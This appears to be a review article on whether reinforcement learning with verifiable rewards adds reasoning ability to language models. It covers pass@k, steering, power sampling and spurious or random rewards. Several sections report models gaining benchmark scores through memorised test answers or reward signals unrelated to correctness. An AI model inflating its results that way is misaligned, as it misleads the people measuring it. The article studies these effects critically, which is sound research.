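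Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to classify 200,000 random documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, another mathematical collection, and found that checking and backtracking were infrequent. This fits with the forum finding, because a small share of a huge collection can still contain many examples.

Differences in pretraining could also explain why Qwen-2.5-3B learned the Countdown puzzle so much better than Llama-3.2-3B. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards more often than even Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than 20 times its size. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of these behaviors than Llama-3.2-3B but still rarely backtracked.

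Gandhi and colleagues then tested the idea by further pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on different data. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that showed the four habits and a control set that hardly did. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and each came to 8.3 million tokens. After pretraining on the first set, Llama improved on Countdown about as much as Qwen-2.5-3B had under the same reinforcement learning, but it improved little after pretraining on the control set.

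This is the strongest evidence that the habits matter and can come from pretraining, because the two sets had the same format and length. Conversely, when the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on empty chains of thought, it stopped using the habits during reinforcement learning.

### Answers written by other models

In that experiment, one language model learned its habits from text written by another. The same could have happened to DeepSeek-V3-Base by accident. DeepSeek pretrained it on web pages and e-books and says it didn't intentionally add synthetic text. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

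Those OpenAI-written answers are very unlikely to include long chains of thought from a reasoning model, because DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data ends before OpenAI previewed o1. If they did, R1-Zero's checking and backtracking could simply be copied from them.

Answers from earlier chatbots are harder to rule out as a source of checking and backtracking. People had been posting them online since late 2022, and they often work through a problem step by step and sometimes end with a check. Their contribution is unknown because nobody can now remove them from DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data and run the training again.

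*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining data also contained a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the model to a large volume of human-written reasoning. According to DeepSeek, this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This account is more modest than the "self-evolution" the paper describes elsewhere, and it is close to the view of Yeo and colleagues, who suspect that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to recombine skills it learned in pretraining.

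### The Qwen2-Math-7B control

To address the worry about contamination, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba. Alibaba had released it before o1 existed, so it could not have learned from o1's answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, against 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had instruction-tuned conventionally. On an exam of 30 problems, that is nearly seven correct answers instead of about two.

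The control shows that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards can beat conventional training without any text from a reasoning model. Leaked knowledge alone can't easily explain this result, since both versions had the same pretraining.

Qwen2-Math-7B's pretraining data could have included answers from earlier chatbots, just as DeepSeek-V3-Base's did. Liu and colleagues note that Alibaba used a chat model's question-and-answer data in pretraining the next version, Qwen2.5-Math, so it may have deliberately included such text in this version too. A higher score also doesn't show that the model began to check its work, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved a good deal when other researchers trained it, without writing longer answers. And results from a 7-billion-weight model that reaches 22.3% can't show where a 671-billion-weight model that reaches 77.9% got its habits of checking and backtracking.

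The control also casts doubt on DeepSeek's explanation that its own early 7-billion-weight model failed because of limited capacity. Qwen2-Math-7B is just as small, but Alibaba had specialized it for mathematics, so pretraining more likely explains the difference. The method may also have differed, because DeepSeek refined GRPO during the project.

### When training strengthens checking

Yeo and colleagues tried to reproduce the growth of self-checking in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with PPO on about 8,000 of the harder MATH questions and tracked five words: "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. The base model already used "recheck", and training did not make it more frequent. Training also did little to increase the use of "retry" and "alternatively".

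Answer length fell and then rose in this run. The rise resembled the growth that DeepSeek saw, but length never exceeded the base model's starting length, and as it rose, the model's probabilities moved back towards those of the base model. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the base model was pulling the model back to its old, longer answers.

They offer two possible reasons why the habit didn't grow. A model of this size may lack the capacity to develop it quickly, or Alibaba may have pretrained it on so many short MATH-like solutions that it had settled into a short style. A third possible reason is that their set-up capped answers at 4,096 tokens, which left limited room for second attempts. If checks rarely correct an answer within that limit, the reward does little to encourage more of them.

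Starting from longer reasoning worked better. After the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, it scored 84.0% on MATH-500, and reinforcement learning raised that to 85.9%. They conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens self-checking only under strict conditions, such as a strong base model. Checking and backtracking became more common in Mistral-Small-24B when Zeng and colleagues trained it, so those conditions do occur outside DeepSeek.

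A flat count of reflective words doesn't always mean checking has stayed the same, though. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, the Qwen model at first wrote out its checks, for example noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later in training, it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until it hit the target. Counting reflective words would suggest that checking had declined, even though the model was still testing each attempt.

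Reinforcement learning can also remove reasoning that the base model already had. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem that the model almost never solved. One rewarded answer gave the correct number without any working. Over 58 updates, the average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Here too, the reward made something the base model already did more common, but in this case it was answering without showing any work.

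### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Counting words only measures what a model writes. Other researchers have studied its activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes each token. Adding a suitable set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push a model towards a particular behaviour without changing its weights. If a base model reasons well when pushed at the right moments, it must already be able to carry out the reasoning steps.

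Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. The method has three stages:

1. Software sorts the sentences in the reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a few recognizable components. Checking a result or setting a subgoal could each be one kind.
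2. For each kind, the researchers find a vector that steers the base model towards it.
3. The base model writes an answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two agree on the next token, writing continues as normal. Where they disagree, the reasoning model's activations select a kind of step, and the software steers the base model towards it.

The researchers then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models this combination, or hybrid, closed. The table compares three reasoning models, all based on Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 61% on MATH-500 in this test.

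| Reasoning model | Training | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1's solutions | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but the individual results average about 8% for the four distilled models and reach 11% only if QwQ-32B is included. Both figures are far below 76%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation also teaches new ones.

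For the reinforcement-learning models, the software steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens, so the base model produced most of the text without steering. Control experiments on two of these models also support the method. The full procedure closed about 77% of the gap between them and their base models, compared with 20% to 28% when the kind of step was chosen at random. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse than it was without steering.

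The 76% average overstates the result because it includes GSM8K, the easiest test, and very small models that had gained little from training and so had little gap to close. For the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the hybrid closed only about half of the gap on the two harder tests. The other half could be something that reinforcement learning added, or steering may just be a clumsy way to bring out what the base model can do.

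The hybrid also relies on the reasoning model to detect each disagreement with the base model and choose the next kind of step, and knowing when to check may be most of the skill. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the experiment covers much shorter reasoning than R1-Zero's. The four models trained only by reinforcement learning all started from Qwen2.5, whose pretraining may have included many worked answers, so the share could be lower for a model like DeepSeek-V3-Base.

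### Thirteen features that seem to be new

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* looks for anything that training adds. The researchers took 29 saved versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from one reinforcement learning run and used a variant of the sparse autoencoder to break down their activations into components called features. They scored a feature highly if it responded strongly to words typical of reasoning and weakly to other text.

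Most of the reasoning features that grew stronger already existed in the base model, including those for defining variables, marking conclusions and linking causes to effects. Another 13 started with scores near zero and rose steadily. The researchers describe four of these:

- one responds to the stock phrase that introduces the final answer in its box
- one responds to the openings of structured steps, such as "Identify the condition"
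- one responds to "we can write", just before a new equation
- one responds to words that narrate an action, such as "test" and "using"

None of the four is for checking or backtracking. A verifier looks for the boxed answer, so it is no surprise that training encouraged it.

The researchers argue that reinforcement learning built these features from scratch. That is possible, but their evidence doesn't settle it. They trained the autoencoder on the final model, so its features fit that model best and could miss how the base model represented the same things. A low early score may also mean only that the model seldom used a phrase, even one like "we can write" that surely appeared many times in the mathematics it was pretrained on.

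New features were not necessarily useful either. The researchers trained copies of the model on problems of different difficulty. The hardest problems produced 35 features that the other groups did not, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Some of the 35 related to logical implication and introducing assumptions, but the researchers think many of the rest are statistical artefacts. The model trained only on the hardest problems averaged 31.9% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.9% for the base model and 38.1% for the model trained on medium problems.

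## Does the training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, as the steering experiments suggest, a trained model should solve the same problems as its base model, only more often. Ordinary accuracy can't test this, because a model that improves from 10% to 40% on an exam may have become able to solve new problems, or it may now solve on its first try problems that used to take it ten. Researchers call the gain "sharpening" if it comes entirely from solving old problems more reliably.

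### What many tries reveal

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, can separate new ability from existing ability made more reliable. If a single try succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single try. After training, it has a 60% chance on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
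|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 4 | 19% | 78% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

With one try per problem, the trained model is nearly ten times as good as the base model. From 32 tries onwards the base model is ahead, because after training the model could no longer solve a fifth of the problems. If training had made the model more reliable without any losses, the two models would solve the same share of problems given enough tries. If it had added ability, the trained model would stay ahead however many tries both got.

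Pass@k with a large k does not show most of what training improves. With 256 tries, a model will almost certainly solve a problem at least once whether its success rate per try is 5% or 60%, so pass@256 changes only when a success rate rises from near zero or falls to near zero.

### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly with trained models that other groups had released. For mathematics, they tested the *SimpleRL-Zoo* versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models on six problem sets, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematical questions about images, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

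The trained models led at one try, but in all three fields the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. Two models that were especially strong on AIME 2024, one of them from Liu and colleagues, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still lost the lead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's three-dollar test on the newer Qwen3-14B, found the same pattern, with the trained version 2.1 points ahead at one try and the base model ahead at 64.

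Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the model's scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
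| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 450, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems within 256 tries than the base model did. Nearly all of that drop came after step 150, when most of the gain in pass@1 had already occurred. At step 150, pass@256 on MATH-500 was slightly above the base model's, so the drop seems to result more from continued training than from reinforcement learning itself.

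Almost all the problems the trained models solved were ones their base models had also solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had not solved.

Pass@k can detect new ability. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves, while current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits.

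### Lucky guesses

A program that guessed AIME answers at random would get about 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Language models don't guess that evenly, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is still weak evidence that a model can really solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked for this risk by hand. They removed 12 AIME problems that the base model occasionally got right without writing out any reasoning. For the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate under 5%, they read every chain of thought that reached the right answer. Leaving out an ambiguous case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems, and the trained model to four of six. On GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore genuine, although the AIME check covers only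 about a dozen cases. The programming results are more convincing because a program that passes a full set of tests is hardly ever a guess.

Another part of their argument is weaker. They measured perplexity, an average of how unlikely each token of a text is under the base model, and found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity can stay low even when the base model would almost never choose a decisive token. In a 1,000-token answer, one token that the base model would choose once in a million times raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

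### Better answers without training

If training only sharpens a model, sharpening the base model's probabilities directly should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, which makes likely answers even more likely.

An example adapted from theirs shows how this differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way of favouring likely text. Suppose a model writes two tokens, producing AB 40% of the time, BA 30% and BB 30%. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081, so AB's share rises to 61%. Low-temperature sampling applies the power to one token at a time. Because the first token is B 60% of the time, this favours starting with B, and AB's share falls to 16%.

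It is impossible to list every possible long answer, so the method works by revision. It writes a block of 192 tokens, then ten times picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. Each time it keeps either the new version or the old one, favoring text to which the base model assigns higher probability. Then it moves to the next block. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once, and it needs no verifier. The scores below are for MATH-500.

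| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of the gain from GRPO. Low temperature alone recovered more than half, so much of the apparent gain from training comes from comparing it with a poor sampling method. GRPO barely helped Phi-3.5-mini, so the comparison for that model is not very informative. Answers averaged under 700 tokens, far shorter than R1-Zero's.

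The result holds up less well on hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling brought no consistent gain on these problems, and more of its answers ended without a final result. Even on MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three pairs of models. These figures differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues used sampling at a fairly low temperature as their baseline.

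They then let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain with no other intervention. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%.

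In a control, the software used the same opening but inserted the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement. Accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's choices. Training therefore did more than sharpen the base model's existing preferences, but the trained model's choices may still be ones that the base model makes occasionally. At 256 tries the two were level, with the base model at 61.6% and the trained model at 61.4%.

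### Small steps multiply

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept that training sharpens existing skills, and argue that new abilities arise this way. Long problems are hard because the chances of getting each step right multiply, if the steps succeed independently. The table compares a model that gets each step right 30% of the time with one that does so 70% of the time.

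| Steps | 30% per step: one try | 30% per step: 256 tries | 70% per step: one try | 70% per step: 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 412 | 46% | 1 in 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 169,000 | 0.15% | 1 in 35 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | about 0 | 1 in 1,250 | 18% |

Each step becomes a little more than twice as reliable, which makes the model almost 4,800 times as likely to solve the 10-step problem. The weaker model could already do each step some of the time, but it would almost never write the complete solution.

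Wang, Li and colleagues use the 5-step case, where success rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. At 0.24%, a model would solve the problem at least once in 128 tries about 27% of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 92% of the time, so the problem isn't quite out of reach, although they treat it that way. Their argument is much stronger at 10 steps or more.

One study tested this with problems in invented systems of arithmetic. In one system, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards, and the average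 success rate on those tasks was about 60%. Multiplying a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Guessing can't explain gains of this size, and the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, because the rules were invented. However, failing 128 times shows only that the success rate was probably below about 2.3%, so a base model might have solved many of these tasks with 1,024 tries. The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

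### Longer runs and harder problems

The main empirical reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. According to the 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, found that the set of solvable problems kept growing on some hard coding tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but levelled off on others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* suggests that both results can hold because early training exploits what already works, which can narrow the range of solvable problems, while prolonged training explores and widens that range.

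Training length alone can't be the answer, because the losses in Yue and colleagues' own run grew with training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw the same in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

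Their explanation is that most updates in ordinary training can't raise pass@256 but still narrow the range of answers the model writes, which makes it fail on other problems. Training samples eight answers for each problem. If even one is right, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, which already puts its pass@256 at almost exactly 100%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether training can add ability by updating the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but in their set-up a wrong answer scores −1, so training pushes the model away from its failed attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder sets. A refined version of the method reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, against 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, a gain of three problems out of 30 over the base model. On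 three other sets, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total can fall despite real gains. However, a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time, so some of these gains may be on problems that the base model could already solve.

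Two smaller results point in different directions:

- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to saved versions of a model from partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first imitated solutions to the same questions, the reinforcement learning only sharpened it. A gain at 32 tries is weak evidence of new ability, though, because Zhang and colleagues' trained model was still more than 8 points ahead at 64 tries and level at 256.
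- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picks out 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model got wrong before training and right after it. The untrained model solved 60% of them within 4 tries and all 29 within 64. Yet when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring, which they count as a modest gain in reasoning.

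### What changes inside the model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's values during training and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. In their main run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, while in supervised fine-tuning of the same model the values clustered around 0.4. The pattern held for models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights and for three algorithms. The log probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts also changed steadily, and those of "wait" and "but" rose.

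The weights follow a predictable path during training. The researchers alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 steps in which they only moved the weights further in the same direction. After 180 real steps, the model matched the AIME 2024 accuracy that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach.

They attribute the straight lines to noise in a right-or-wrong reward. Over many updates the noise cancels out, leaving the direction shared by the most common successful answers. They prove that, if the weights stay close to their starting point, GRPO keeps pushing along the average direction of the answers that succeeded at the start. This fits sharpening well, although assuming small changes already largely rules out anything else.

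A model can also improve abruptly while its weights move in a straight line. If the success rate per step rises evenly from 30% to 50% to 70%, the chance of solving a 10-step problem rises from 1 in 169,000 to 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 35.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested whether reinforcement learning changed how well arithmetic mistakes could be detected from a model's activations. They used 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from steps 200 to 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes, such as adding 3 to a number, in its correct GSM8K solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the activations. For mistakes made by adding 3, the classifiers' AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 versions, with no clear trend. Results for two other kinds of mistake were equally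 flat.

In a control that makes the flat result more informative, the same method distinguished early versions of the model from late ones at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but hardly at all at the reasoning steps. The training seems to have changed how the model produces answers while leaving its internal representation of these mistakes unchanged. The study covers one small model and one skill, and accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%. It also includes no version from before step 200, so it could have missed an early change.

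### Where the two sides disagree about words

Some of the dispute is over what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so a definition has to limit the number of tries, and any limit is a choice. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time probably has the ability if the limit is 1,024 tries and probably lacks it if the limit is 128. Wang, Li and colleagues set a stricter standard, a success rate of one in eight. Both groups accept that training makes a model better at steps it could already take, but they disagree on whether to call the resulting solution new.

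In Bangera and Gupta's model, pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* defines a rise in pass@k at large k as expansion, so by its definition the same result would be evidence that training added ability.

Other disagreements are factual, and experiments have partly settled them. Pass@256 fell in the ordinary runs of Yue and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, but it rose when Chen and colleagues changed which problems drove the updates. The fall therefore comes from a common way of training, not from a fixed limit of reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities reproduces most of the gain on easier problems with some models, but little of it on AIME. The models in these experiments have between 1 billion and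 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for a model the size of R1-Zero.

The most important factual question is the base model's true success rate on the newly solved problems. If it is 1 in 400, a user could have found the solution by sampling the base model repeatedly, and it is reasonable to call the gain sharpening. If it is 1 in 29 billion, no feasible amount of sampling would find the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues' chains stop at five operations, where the base model's success rate may still be closer to 1 in 400. Chains of 20 operations, with answers too long to guess, would test the stronger claim that training adds ability.

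## Does the reward have to be correct?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and using a coin toss to decide whether each answer earned a reward of 1 or 0. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

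They also tried other rewards on the same model:

| An answer earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| it was correct | +29.1 points |
| it matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 points |
| it matched a known wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| the coin toss came up heads | +21.4 points |
| it put anything at all in the answer box | +13.8 points |

Rewarding wrong answers may still reinforce useful reasoning. The rewarded answers were the wrong ones that the untrained model gave most often, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the truth and came from mostly sound working. A random reward is unrelated to the quality of the answer or the working. Its success can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being right, because most of the unrewarded ones would then be right too, and GRPO pushes those down just as hard.

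Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained little from random, wrong-answer or layout rewards, and some got worse. OLMo-2-7B improved clearly only when the reward was correct.

### A better prompt does almost as much

The starting score of 49.4% was measured with Alibaba's standard prompt. The untrained model scored 68.8% when Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless filler text (lorem ipsum) before each question, and 69.0% when Liu and colleagues gave it the question alone. Random rewards therefore raised the score about as much as a better prompt would have, while true rewards raised it to 78.5%, nearly ten points higher.

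Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, found the same problem with the chat template, the standard wrapper that marks a user's question. The template lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and much of the apparent gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one with ordinary prompting, which requires no extra training.

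So the untrained model had ability that its standard prompt failed to bring out, but this doesn't explain how random rewards could bring it out.

### Does the algorithm amplify what the model already does?

Shao and colleagues first explained the result as a side effect of clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, which in their set-up is 20% in either direction. Clipping can keep random upward and downward pushes from cancelling out on average, as they would without it.

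If a token starts with a probability of 0.02, rewarded answers stop pushing it up once it passes 0.024, but unrewarded answers still push it down. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so rewarded answers never stop pushing it up. Unrewarded answers stop pushing it down once it falls below 0.68. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, whatever the reward.

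The likely behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python. About 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run any and generated the output as text. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, that shift would have raised accuracy to about 59.5%, which accounts for roughly 10 points of the 21-point gain. Shao and colleagues also found that discouraging repetitive text helped the model, so writing code is only one of the behaviours involved.

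This explains why other models didn't benefit. Llama models wrote no code, and a fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B wrote code 98% of the time but was right less often when it did. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the accuracy of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6.

The evidence for clipping itself is weaker. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, random rewards brought no gain on average, but results varied widely between runs and a few reached high accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test and often saw gains without clipping, while some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.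 But under random rewards the ordinary part is noise that averages out, so a small steady push from clipping can outweigh it over many updates. The runs that improved without clipping do show that it isn't necessary.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gains to clipping more firmly in their revised version of February 2026 than in the first. They add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

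### Had the model seen the test problems?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the MATH-500 problems, perhaps from public code repositories that store them with their solutions. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which are newer than the models.

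That is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't explain why a model that had memorised the answers scored only 49.4%. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that training on spurious rewards switches the model from working out answers to recalling them. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards for wrong answers, it became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text, including the questions. Llama and OLMo models became worse at predicting both. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to layers 18 to 20, and could raise or lower the model's accuracy by scaling particular neurons in the layers they had identified.

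However, they treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which weakens their argument by assuming part of what they set out to show. They also report that the Minerva problems showed one of the two largest shifts under spurious rewards, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced only one of the 272 Minerva problems in Wu and colleagues' completion test. Either the test misses some kinds of exposure, or memorised questions don't account for all of the gain.

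For a test with no leaked answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them. The results were much clearer than on MATH-500:

- With a correct reward, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 tries by the untrained model.
- With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on 5-step problems mostly disappeared on 10-step ones.
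- With reversed rewards, performance collapsed.

Besides being new, these problems differ from MATH-500 in that their answers are long decimals, so the researchers gave partial credit for close answers, and evaluating an arithmetic expression doesn't require the model to find a method. AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison, since it is newer than the models Shao and colleagues tested. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, the weak and spurious rewards changed the model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards had a clear advantage. Changes this small could be due to chance, but most of the benefit of the weak and spurious rewards seems to have disappeared.

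### Are stronger models harder to harm?

Chen, Li and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how good the model already is. They again used random rewards without clipping, to train a Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then training became unstable and the score fell sharply. With clipping, it improved by a similar amount. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't make comparable gains, although it may have been trained on the same test problems as the larger Qwen2.5-Math model.

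Chen, Li and colleagues argue that rewarding answers by coin toss does less damage to a strong model, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are right. True rewards would give the right answers a total advantage of 12 × 4/16 = 3, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The researchers show that random rewards lose all of this advantage on average. With 15 right answers, the average loss is only 15 × 1/16 ≈ 0.94.

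But true rewards would also have given those 15 answers a total advantage of only 0.94. On average, random rewards remove the entire signal in both cases, and the strong model loses less because it had less to gain from true rewards. This can explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

The distilled Llama model isn't a clean test of contamination either. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

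### Identical answers and identical coin tosses

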